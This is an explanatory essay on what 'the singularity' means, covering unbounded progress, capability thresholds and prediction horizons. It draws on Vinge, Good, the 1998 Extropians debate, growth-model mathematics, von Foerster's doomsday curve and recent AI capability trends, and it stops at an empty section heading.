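# What counts as the singularity: unbounded progress, a threshold in agent capability, or a limit relative to the observer

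## What do people mean by "the singularity", and what do they disagree about?

The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is a hypothetical future point at which technology changes human life so deeply that earlier experience is no longer a guide to what follows. People use the word to mean at least three different things. Some mean technical progress that keeps accelerating, perhaps without limit. Some mean the arrival of agents, artificial or human in origin, that are more intelligent than any human alive today. Others mean a date beyond which present-day humans can no longer predict or understand events. All three could happen together, and popular accounts often treat them as a single event, but each could also happen without the others.

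### Where the word came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving regularly. The function 1/x goes to infinity as x approaches zero, and SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains the technological metaphor with cases of this kind, including the vanishingly small volume that contains a black hole's mass in theoretical models. A function can also have a singular point without going to infinity. The absolute value of x is zero at x = 0, but its slope jumps there from −1 to +1. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer most closely associated with the technological use of the word, meant it in this broader sense. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, described it as a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

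The earliest use of "singularity" for technological change that Vinge knew of goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir published the year after von Neumann's death, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and how it was changing human life. Progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam's account is a one-sentence summary with no transcript behind it, and it doesn't mention machines smarter than people. It comes directly after von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science altogether.

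*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes at length a 1965 argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good about machines more intelligent than people. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In this passage Good describes superhuman agents and acceleration, but he does not claim that the future becomes unknowable.

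That claim began as a problem in writing fiction. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first use of the word in print to a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*. In an early remark reprinted in Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, he complained that a writer who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In 1993 he gave the idea its best-known form in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, which predicted the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected progress to speed up sharply once greater-than-human minds were driving it, and he described science-fiction writers as running into "an opaque wall across the future". The paper therefore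 contains all three meanings, but Vinge put superhuman intelligence first. He wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil moved the emphasis back to the rate of progress in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) sets out the steps of his central idea, the "law of accelerating returns". The methods from one stage of technical evolution help to build the next, so progress grows exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more resources, and the rate of exponential growth rises. In the book's closing pages, *Singularity is Near Epilogue*, Kurzweil adds that a civilisation able to create and colonise other universes could raise its intelligence above any given finite level, and he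 compares this with singularities in mathematical functions.

Several later writers have preferred narrower terms. Bostrom, in *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of *Superintelligence*, sets aside the "miscellaneous notions" that people group under "the singularity". The research organisation Forethought writes of an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the singularity hypothesis, still uses the older word. Thorstad (2024) describes the singularity as a "fundamental discontinuity in human history" after which our fate depends largely on our dealings with artificial agents.

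### Terms

A few terms keep the different claims apart.

- Unbounded progress: growth of some measure of technology or intelligence that no ceiling stops. It need not reach infinity on any date. A quantity that doubles every two years eventually passes every finite level, yet it has a finite value on every day of the calendar.
- Finite-time singularity: the mathematical case in which a growing quantity goes to infinity at a definite date T, as 1/(T − t) does when the time t approaches T.
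- Capability threshold: the point at which some agent first exceeds the best humans at a stated range of mental work.
- Intelligence explosion: a feedback loop in which more capable agents build still more capable ones, faster each time.
- Weak and strong superhumanity: Vinge's distinction between a human-like mind that merely runs faster and a mind that is better in kind.
- Unmodified human: a person whose mental abilities have had no boost from technology built into or merged with the mind.
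- Upgraded agent: a mind, of human or artificial origin, whose abilities rise along with the technology around it.
- Prediction horizon: the time beyond which a given observer can no longer usefully predict or understand events. Two observers can have different horizons on the same day.
- Calendar time and subjective time: time by an ordinary clock, and time counted in the thinking steps of a particular mind. A mind that runs a million times faster than a human one lives through nearly two subjective years in a calendar minute.

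### The 1998 exchange

Much of the early criticism of Vinge's idea comes from one organised debate. The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to test anything, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version in particular (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied to those who wrote. The commenters, Vinge and anyone else who wanted to join then debated publicly from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change.

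Thirteen people commented: the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, the physicist Michael Nielsen, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Sandberg and Hanson themselves, and Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter and Damien Sullivan. Invitees who did not contribute included Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economist Hal Varian.

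So the panel was not a cross-section of informed opinion, and Vinge noticed this in his replies. In his earlier conversations, people had usually objected that nobody could build a machine with a human-level mind. Most of these commenters did not raise that objection and instead attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. The exchange is therefore a good source of arguments about what the singularity would be like, but not of arguments that it will never happen.

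Hanson's plan to hold everyone to a single concept failed. In *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he complains that many people expect big, fast change but few agree on what it is or why they expect it. He had supposed that Vinge had a specific theory to examine, but five days later he gave up and concluded that Vinge meant little more than that big changes will come when superhumans do. Yudkowsky responded to the confusion with a parody in biblical verse, in which the singularity appears to a mathematician, a nanotechnologist, an economist and a "cognitive engineer" (himself), and each recognises his own subject in it.

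### Three ways of sorting the meanings

In his comment, Bostrom split Vinge's idea into three claims. Verticality is the claim that technological development becomes extremely fast, so that a graph of progress against time is nearly vertical. Superintelligence is the claim that intelligence greater than human comes into existence. Unpredictability is the claim that past some point we can know almost nothing about the future. Bostrom stressed that this last claim is strong, because it means that we cannot get such knowledge, not just that we lack it.

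Sandberg had already divided the term's meanings differently, as Broderick reported in his comment. In the Transcension, augmentation or uploading (running a copy of a person's mind on a computer) turns humans into something more than human, completely different and unknowable. The Inflexion Point is the moment on an S-shaped curve of progress when growth is fastest and starts to slow. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which things get too strange for us to predict or understand much of what is happening. Vinge agreed that the Wall was part of what he had wanted "singularity" to convey.

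Almost a decade later, Yudkowsky (2007) grouped people rather than events, dividing them into three schools of thought about the singularity and giving each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

The core claim of Accelerating Change is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. Yudkowsky names Kurzweil as an advocate.

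Vinge's Event Horizon school observes that human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, and argues that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything familiar. Its strong claim is that the future after smarter-than-human minds is absolutely unpredictable, because you must be at least as smart as a mind to know what it will do. For example, anyone who could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves would have to play at its level.

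The Intelligence Explosion school, to which Good and Yudkowsky belong, holds that technology will improve minds, which will then make better technology for improving minds. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement led to only half of another, the first would produce a total of two, counting itself (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), and the process would die out. If each leads to more than one, the total keeps growing until something outside the process, such as a physical limit, stops it.

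The three lists line up roughly like this:

| | Fast growth | Superhuman agents | Limit on foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Verticality | Superintelligence | Unpredictability |
| Sandberg's early division | Inflexion Point | Transcension | Wall, or Prediction Horizon |
| Yudkowsky | Accelerating Change | Intelligence Explosion | Event Horizon |

Some of these definitions do not fit neatly into the columns. An intelligence explosion belongs in two, since it is a mechanism by which superhuman agents would cause fast growth. Transcension is a change in humans themselves, whereas a superintelligence could appear in a laboratory and leave every human unchanged. The Inflexion Point is close to the opposite of unbounded progress. On the S-shaped curve that Sandberg writes down, knowledge X grows at the rate r(K − X)X, where K is the most that anyone can know and r is a constant. Growth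 is fastest when X reaches half of K, at a speed of rK²/4, and slows after that. Yudkowsky does not count this as a theory of the singularity, because a definition of the moment of fastest growth has no premises or conclusions to argue about.

Even so, Sandberg surveys nine meanings from the literature, finds the same three main groups, and credits Bostrom with identifying them first. He thinks few people, if any, defend the ninth meaning, which is that progress becomes infinite in finite time. He regrets that the word "singularity" encourages critics to assume everyone holds this view and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

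### How the meanings come apart

According to Yudkowsky, the three core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict, so a person who believes in "the singularity" in all three strong senses has contradictory beliefs. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. Anyone who holds the strong Event Horizon view must object that humans can't predict what smarter minds will do, while the strong Intelligence Explosion view implies that the forecast is too slow, because the new minds would do their research at the speed of transistors rather than neurons.

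The weaker components can also occur separately. Bostrom's example of fast growth without superhuman agents was mature nanotechnology, meaning machines that can assemble nearly anything molecule by molecule. If it came without superintelligence, he would expect very fast progress by today's standards, but he would not call it a singularity, since human designers would need years to work out how to make most things the new way. Vinge agreed, and thought that the tools and the design problems would eventually become so complex that progress as a whole would level off.

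In what Sandberg calls a linear takeover, machines become superhuman without their progress ever accelerating. Human intelligence stays at a fixed level X while machine intelligence grows steadily as a + bt. With made-up numbers, if humans stand at 100 and machines start at 20 and gain 4 points a year, the machines draw level after twenty years and then pass them. In this model, people are also bad at telling apart degrees of intelligence far below their own and good at it near their own level, so the machines would seem stuck for years and then leap ahead. An observer could therefore report a sudden singularity even though machine intelligence had grown at a constant rate. On economic grounds, More also expected gradual change. He thought that even a superintelligence that appeared suddenly would need money, experiments and other people's cooperation, which would slow its effects on the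 world.

Neither fast growth nor superhuman agents necessarily make the future unpredictable. If progress follows smooth curves, it can be forecast however fast it is, which is why proponents of the strong Accelerating Change view are so confident about dates. Bostrom doubted Unpredictability even if both of his other claims were true. If several superhuman agents were competing, he expected ordinary considerations of economic rationality to help predict their behavior. Unpredictability can also arise without superhuman agents, as with share prices, which nobody can forecast a year ahead.

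This led Bostrom to ask what we should say if development becomes vertical and superintelligence arrives, but the future turns out to be fairly predictable. Was there no singularity, or was there one whose nature Vinge had misjudged? Bostrom called the question purely verbal but thought it worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another. Vinge's replies settle part of it. He described Verticality as only a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence, so in his usage a slow singularity is still a singularity. He was less clear about Unpredictability, because his two-point summary from 1998 keeps a milder version of it alongside superhuman intelligence. I would give the question slightly more weight than Bostrom did. If superhuman machines arrived and a decade of slow progress followed, people who had predicted a singularity in the sense of Verticality would have been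 wrong and those who meant Superintelligence would have been right, but without an agreed definition both groups could claim to have been right.

### Rate or threshold, and for whom

People disagree partly about what kind of thing a singularity is. Anyone who says that progress will run away must specify what is growing, in what units, and over what period. Anyone who says that superhuman agents will arrive must specify which mental tasks count and which humans set the standard. Neither claim settles the other, because agents could pass the human level slowly, and progress could be very fast without producing superhuman agents.

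Definitions also differ in whose viewpoint identifies the event. A capability threshold is defined relative to humans, but everyone, including the agent, can agree on when the agent crossed it. A prediction horizon can be dated only once someone specifies whose predictions it limits. The rate of progress depends on the choice of clock. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. For an unmodified human, that is a tenfold speed-up. A mind that thinks ten times faster would experience a hundred subjective years in that decade, so for it progress would continue at about the old pace. Near the end of the mailing-list discussion, Vinge conceded that a person who became more than human would more properly call the singularity a horizon, though he still preferred "singularity".

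## Could progress really become unbounded?

In one sense it could, because even ordinary exponential growth has no upper limit. A deposit that earns 3 percent a year will eventually exceed any given sum. A finite-time singularity is harder to get. Whether an equation allows one depends on how strongly a quantity's growth rate depends on its current size.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

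Let x be the quantity, x₀ its starting level and t the time in years. Linear growth adds the same amount, a, every year, so dx/dt = a and x = x₀ + at.

In exponential growth, the amount added each year is proportional to the current amount, x, so dx/dt = kx. Dividing both sides by x and integrating gives ln x = ln x₀ + kt, or x = x₀e^(kt). The time x takes to grow from x₀ to a higher level X is therefore (1/k) ln(X/x₀). This time increases without limit as X increases, so x never reaches infinity.

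In hyperbolic growth, x grows at a rate proportional to its square, dx/dt = kx², so the percentage growth rate rises with x. Dividing by x² and integrating gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = kt, or x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). The time from x₀ to X is (1/k)(1/x₀ − 1/X), which is less than 1/(kx₀) however large X is. So x passes every finite level before t = 1/(kx₀), when the denominator in the formula for x reaches zero.

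The difference is hard to see at first. Here are the three kinds of growth from a starting level of 1, with a and k both set to 0.1:

| Years elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | infinite |

Someone who measured these quantities with an error of 5 percent could not tell them apart after two years.

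For the general case dx/dt = kx^p, the same steps show that x reaches infinity at T = x₀^(1−p)/(k(p − 1)), provided that p is greater than 1. If p is 1 or less, x never reaches infinity. Growth is exponential in the borderline case, p = 1, and at p = ½, x grows only as the square of time. An exponent slightly above 1 is enough for a finite-time singularity, but the singularity can be much later. With the same constants as in the table, p = 1.1 puts it at 100 years instead of 10.

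Showing that progress is speeding up, even in percentage terms, is not enough to show that it is heading for a singularity in this sense. If dx/dt = kx ln x, where k is positive and x starts above 1, the percentage growth rate rises forever and x eventually outgrows any exponential, but x is still finite on every date.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, applied this mathematics to people. They published the result in *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Most animals compete with one another as their numbers rise, which slows their growth. Humans can communicate, and the three authors suggested that a communicating population forms a coalition against nature, so that more people means better protection from hazards and faster growth. They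 fitted an equation of this kind to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, and got

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost a pure hyperbola. The fraction .87 of a year falls on 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday. The physicist Victor Yakovenko re-examined the fit with modern data, and Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke. The original authors gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way.

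For mid-1960, the formula gives 2.81 billion people. The real figure was 3.03 billion, according to the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2023), so the formula was about 7 percent too low, a typical error for it over the previous two millennia. Population was still ahead of the formula in 1987, when the systems scientist Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". It was also ahead in 1994, roughly halfway to doomsday, as the mathematician Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*.

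In early October 2026 the date is still five weeks away, but the formula has already failed by a wide margin. The last figure in this table is a projection from the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026):

| Date | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Mid-2022 | 42 billion | 8.0 billion |
| July 2026 | 480 billion | 8.2 billion |

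The formula's failure shows much earlier in the growth rate than in the total population. Under the formula, population grows by 0.99/(2026.87 − t) a year, which is about 1.6 percent in 1963, rising to roughly 15 percent in 2020. The real rate peaked at 2.3 percent in 1963 and had dropped below 1 percent by 2020, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. During the 1960s, population grew faster than the formula required, creating a lead that took decades to disappear. This lead also explains why writers disagree about when the fit broke down. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the evident divergence to the late 1970s, while Yakovenko sees the population curve leave the hyperbola only after 2000.

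The growth rate fell because people had fewer children. The average woman had more than five until 1965 and now has fewer than 2.5. Our World in Data attributes the fall mainly to women's education and employment, lower child mortality and the rising cost of bringing up children. Progress that kept more people alive also gave them reasons to have smaller families, so the coalition against nature stopped turning its successes into faster growth.

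Even without that change, human reproduction would have limited growth. On a hyperbola, each doubling takes about half the time left before doomsday. From May 2025, a year and a half before that date, the population would have had to double within the length of a pregnancy, which would have required every woman and girl alive to give birth to twins.

Von Foerster and his colleagues made their prediction conditional, in their subtitle, on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. To hold the population steady, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would have to bring the average family down to slightly more than two children. *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, puts the present world average at about 2.2, so people have nearly reached that target without the mechanism.

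Later attempts to repair the fit show how loosely such data constrain the date. By Yakovenko's account, Johansen and Sornette fitted figures up to 2000 with singularities assumed in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, all close enough to 1, the exponent of a simple hyperbola. The science blog post *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit with doomsday around 2100. Yakovenko prefers 2030 and replaces the infinity with a peak. He changes the time remaining, T − t, into √((T − t)² + τ²), which behaves the same way far from T but never falls to zero. With τ set at 32 years, the modeled population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then declines.

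This version has the merit of being finite, but the new term is based on the shape of the data, not on any account of why people have children. It also conflicts with demographic projections. The Census Bureau expects 9 billion people by 2039 and a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092, and dpa-AFX reports a United Nations estimate of 8.3 billion already. Yakovenko fits World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, so the United Nations estimate does not refute his forecast, but very little further growth would.

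### Loops that feed each other

Von Foerster's curve was wrong about the future, but economists still take seriously the kind of mechanism behind it. Hyperbolic growth can come out of two processes that would each be merely exponential alone. In Yakovenko's derivation, N is population and F stands for whatever helps humans to outcompete other species, such as knowledge and infrastructure. Population grows at a percentage rate proportional to F, and F grows at a percentage rate proportional to N. If either stayed fixed, the other would grow exponentially. Together they keep raising each other's growth rate, and one possible result is

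dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

with T and C constant. While N is small, the first term dominates and growth is close to exponential. As N becomes large, the squared term takes over and the curve turns towards infinity. Yakovenko finds both phases in the record. Up to about 3000 BCE, population needed some 2,800 years to multiply by 2.7, and then it slowly accelerated. But he has to change the constants around 1700, when the speed of growth jumped about fourfold, and he attributes this to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. One equation does not cover the whole of history even on his own account.

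Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, find the same faster-than-exponential growth in economic output as in population, and estimate that both would reach a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They read that date as the centre of a transition to a new regime, which they think has already begun. They don't expect an actual infinity, because friction and the finite size of the world would round off the singularity.

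The fullest attempt to do this for the economy is David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Roodman took estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and fitted an equation in which output grows in proportion to a power of itself, with random shocks added at every moment. The shocks produce a range of possible paths instead of one curve, and their effects last, so a plague or a good century changes the starting point for everything afterwards. His exponent is about 1.55, above the critical value of 1, so a doubling of output tends to raise the growth rate by nearly half. The median path reaches infinity in 2047.

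Roodman does not expect infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy has been unstable over the long run, and notes that once natural resources are added to the model, the instability can lead to collapse as well as explosion. The past century also fits his model poorly. Hanson pointed out in a 1998 post to the Extropians list that rates of progress rose greatly over a hundred thousand years, but only until about a century ago. A model of this kind can explain the steadier century since then only as bad luck, whereas a critic can argue that the feedback has weakened, as it did with population. More people used to mean more ideas, and richer societies used to have more people, but greater wealth no longer leads to more people.

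Machines could restore it, because a society can turn income into more machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions for two kinds of growth explosion. In the milder kind, the growth rate rises without limit but output remains finite on every date, while in the other, output becomes infinite at a finite date. The milder kind can follow if machines take over all the work of producing goods. Output is then proportional to capital times technology, and if technology improves by a steady percentage each year, the economy's growth rate rises for as long as this continues.

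For a true finite-time singularity, capital and ideas must feed each other strongly enough. Let output be A^σK^α, where K is capital, A the stock of ideas and the workforce is fixed. Society invests a constant share of its output, and new ideas arrive at the rate K^βA^φ. An α below 1 means that extra capital yields diminishing returns, and a φ below 1 means that each further 1 percent improvement in ideas takes more effort than the last. Leaving aside wear and tear on capital, output reaches infinity in finite time if

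σβ > (1 − α)(1 − φ)

The left side is the strength of the loop, meaning how much ideas raise output times how much capital speeds up the search for ideas. The right side is the combined drag of the two kinds of diminishing returns. Suppose, for illustration, that σ is 1 and α is 0.4. If φ is 0, β must be greater than 0.6. If the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster, so that φ is −1, β must be greater than 1.2, so doubling the machines devoted to research must more than double the pace of research.

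This condition doesn't require machines to do everything, but Aghion and his co-authors describe how a few remaining human tasks could hold the whole economy back. If a task is essential and has no substitute, making everything else cheaper and better adds less and less to output. The economy ends up growing only as fast as the essential task that improves most slowly.

### Yudkowsky's doubling series

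The finite-time argument that participants in the 1998 exchange took most seriously came from an essay by Yudkowsky called "Staring into the Singularity". It starts from the regular doubling of computer speeds, which human researchers achieve about every two years. Yudkowsky supposes that computers become equivalent to human researchers around 2035 and take over the job. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes two years of their subjective time but only one year on the calendar. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

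2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The speed after t years is 4/(4 − t), so it reaches 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half. This is the hyperbola from the start of the section, with dx/dt = x²/4.

Hanson called this the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, but objected that it was unclear whose computing power was supposed to determine the rate of progress. If it was that of all humanity, including human brains, he argued that past evidence contradicted the theory. The human population grew enormously for most of history without improving computer hardware, and it had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in doubling times. If only the thinking devoted to hardware research counted, doubling times should have shrunk as the industry hired more engineers, and he did not believe that they had.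 He also did not think that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the time to the next doubling.

In his original comment on Vinge, Hanson argued that improvements get harder to find because engineers make the easiest ones first. People who imagine an engineer repeatedly making itself 1 percent smarter assume that the task stays equally hard. Students learn faster as they learn how to learn, yet the value of further schooling eventually falls. Better computers had made engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's Law, because their design problems had also become harder.

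Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the series as an introduction to positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He considered it implausible as a real scenario, since nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He thought it was conservative, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. His serious claim was that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made. He added that people who study positive feedback know it pushes systems to extremes.

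That claim is true of the hyperbola, but it is also true of exponential growth, such as a bank deposit earning compound interest. In the equation dx/dt = kx, the rate also depends on how far x has gone. Damien Sullivan made this point on the list. He observed that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, so the loop Yudkowsky described was running in 1998 and producing exponential growth. He accepted that computers would do more and more of the work, but saw no reason why growth would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential."

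More recent work on AI has made Sullivan's question measurable in principle. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider AI systems that do all the research needed to improve AI software while the number of chips stays the same. They define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort put into it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1, because better software speeds up research more than the growing difficulty slows it down. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI does all the research.

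In the simplest version, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. At r = 1 this factor is 1 and growth is exponential. Yudkowsky's factor of ½ is the limit as r goes to infinity, because he assumed that every doubling requires the same amount of thinking. His series is therefore an extreme case, and Hanson's objection amounts to saying that r is finite. A singularity is still possible with a finite r. If the first doubling takes two years and r = 1.2, the factor is 0.89 and all the doublings together take a finite time of about 18 years, compared with four years for Yudkowsky's factor. With the same first doubling and r = 0.8, the factor is 1.19 and the tenth doubling alone takes nine and a half years.

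Eth and Davidson conclude from the available estimates that the feedback could well overcome diminishing returns. These estimates come from a period when humans did the research using ever more chips, and it is hard to separate the researchers' contribution from that of the chips they used for experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, a million extra AI researchers would mostly be waiting for hardware. There is also no reason for r to stay constant. It could be above 1 for the first several doublings and drop below 1 as software approaches the best that a given chip can run, in which case an intelligence explosion would begin but then end.

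### Friction and the limits of physics

Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, made the most general objection in 1998. He argued that any singularity disappears if you add "a simple resistive term" to the equation, and that the real world always has one. His examples were glitches, power failures and the hostility of people left behind.

Resistance can reliably keep hyperbolic growth from reaching infinity only if it strengthens faster than the feedback driving the growth. If the drag is proportional to x, so that dx/dt = kx² − cx, a quantity that starts below c/k shrinks away, but one that starts above it still reaches infinity in a finite time, because the squared term outgrows the drag. If the drag grows as the cube of x, so that dx/dt = kx² − cx³, the quantity levels off at x = k/c. Power failures that occur at a constant rate would therefore only delay a singularity, whereas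 a shortage that gets worse with each step of growth could prevent it. More relied on this second kind of resistance when he predicted a "Surge" instead of a singularity.

Vinge replied to Benford that it would be interesting to see how the resistive term would appear, and that some supposedly immutable barriers might turn out to be misconceptions. But he told McCluskey that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was that it suggested something was going infinite, "which I certainly did not mean".

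Vinge also proposed a law under which progress would hardly accelerate. According to "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. If hardware power doubles every two years, this maximum rises by the same fixed amount every two years, so exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in effectiveness. Vinge offered the law as an explanation that analysts might give in 2050 if superhuman machines had failed to appear. He did not claim that it was true, and he admitted that he had no measure of effectiveness.

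Physics limits how fast a computer can run, even if engineering does not. Under quantum mechanics, the maximum number of distinct steps a system can go through in a second is proportional to its energy. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second if all its mass were converted into energy. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about 109 doublings to reach that limit, which would take more than two centuries at two years per doubling.

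Yudkowsky's series runs into a physical limit much sooner. Its 27th doubling takes less than a second, and its 57th takes less than a nanosecond, during which light travels less than 30 centimetres. At some point before the 57th doubling, the machines would have to design and build new hardware in less time than a signal takes to cross the workshop.

A civilisation could get around a limit on computation per kilogram by using more kilograms, but it can't collect them faster than light. The volume it can reach grows at most as the cube of time, so if there is a maximum amount of computation per unit of volume, total computation must eventually grow more slowly than any exponential. Computing power therefore can't become infinite on any date, at least under known physics. This limit barely constrains growth over the next century, because it is so far above present machines that a person living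 through growth towards it would find it hard to tell from unlimited growth.

### What current AI trends can show

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes half of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, against about 196 days since 2019. A hyperbola would produce a shrinking doubling time, but so would a change from one exponential trend to a steeper one. Later readings favour the second explanation, because on a hyperbola the doubling time should have kept falling. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) puts it at about four months for a stricter version of the measure, in which the model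 must succeed 80 percent of the time.

Newer models' time horizons are also passing 16 hours, above which METR considers measurements with its current tasks unreliable. In any case, an infinite time horizon would mean only that a model succeeded on at least half of the tasks of every length. A sufficiently patient and careful worker might manage that without having infinite ability.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Epoch puts the average gain since September 2024 at 14 points a year. This growth is close to linear, while METR's horizon doubled repeatedly over the same period. The two results are compatible because the index has no natural unit. If each extra point corresponds to multiplying the length of feasible tasks by a constant, linear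 growth in the index means exponential growth in the horizon.

The choice of scale can create or remove an infinity. When Yakovenko plots 1/N, the inverse of world population, von Foerster's doomsday becomes the point where a falling straight line meets zero. Anyone who says that progress will become infinite therefore has to explain why their chosen quantity is the right one to measure. The answer is obvious for population, because people are counted in whole numbers, but nobody has found a comparable unit for intelligence.

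Chislenko noted a further problem in 1998. Enthusiasts, he said, had first plotted population, then energy use once population growth slowed, and then expansion into space once energy use slowed too. They turned to computer memory and speed before expansion into space had time to slow. He thought we pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, so all of history looks like preparation for its explosion. Vinge agreed that people behave this way, but he thought computing deserved more attention than the earlier measures because there was a plausible connection between powerful computers and superhuman intelligence. He was right to rely on a mechanism, but this one supports a forecast of superhuman machines much better than a forecast of infinite growth.

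In September 2026 the magazine *Exame* reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers, who wrote that, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate research projects that take several months by mid-2028. This would be an enormous change, but a project of several months is a finite task, and exponential progress would be enough to automate it.

No series of measurements could establish a finite-time singularity, because every measurement is finite and a hyperbola looks much like an exponential until shortly before the singularity. Von Foerster had two thousand years of data, and his curve still failed within a lifetime. AI researchers have less than a decade of comparable scores. Over that period, companies also spent far more each year on chips and staff, so much of the growth came from outside the feedback loop. Doubling times that kept shrinking while spending and chips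 stayed level would be better evidence of explosive feedback. Even then, the data would show only that the exponent had been above 1 so far.

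## What would it mean for the singularity to be a threshold in agent capability?

On this definition, the singularity happens when some agent first becomes more intelligent than any human, whether or not progress then speeds up. Arguments about infinite growth therefore matter much less. In his 1998 replies, Vinge reduced his idea to two points. He said that creating superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that such intelligence would lead to forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past."

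Strictly speaking, this is a pair of forecasts rather than a definition, since both could be true even if a war stopped anyone from ever building a superhuman mind. But the event Vinge has in mind is clear enough. It occurs when an agent first exceeds human intelligence. The threshold is set relative to humans, but whether an agent has crossed it doesn't depend on the observer, just as a mountain's height above sea level doesn't depend on who measures it.

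Whether progress is understandable, however, depends on who is trying to understand it. Vinge doesn't specify who, though he evidently means people like his readers, since a superhuman engineer would presumably understand its own designs. His summary therefore combines an agent crossing a capability threshold with a limit on what observers can understand, and one could occur without the other. A machine might surpass every human scientist yet explain its discoveries so well that people found them easier to follow than quantum mechanics.

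### How far above which humans?

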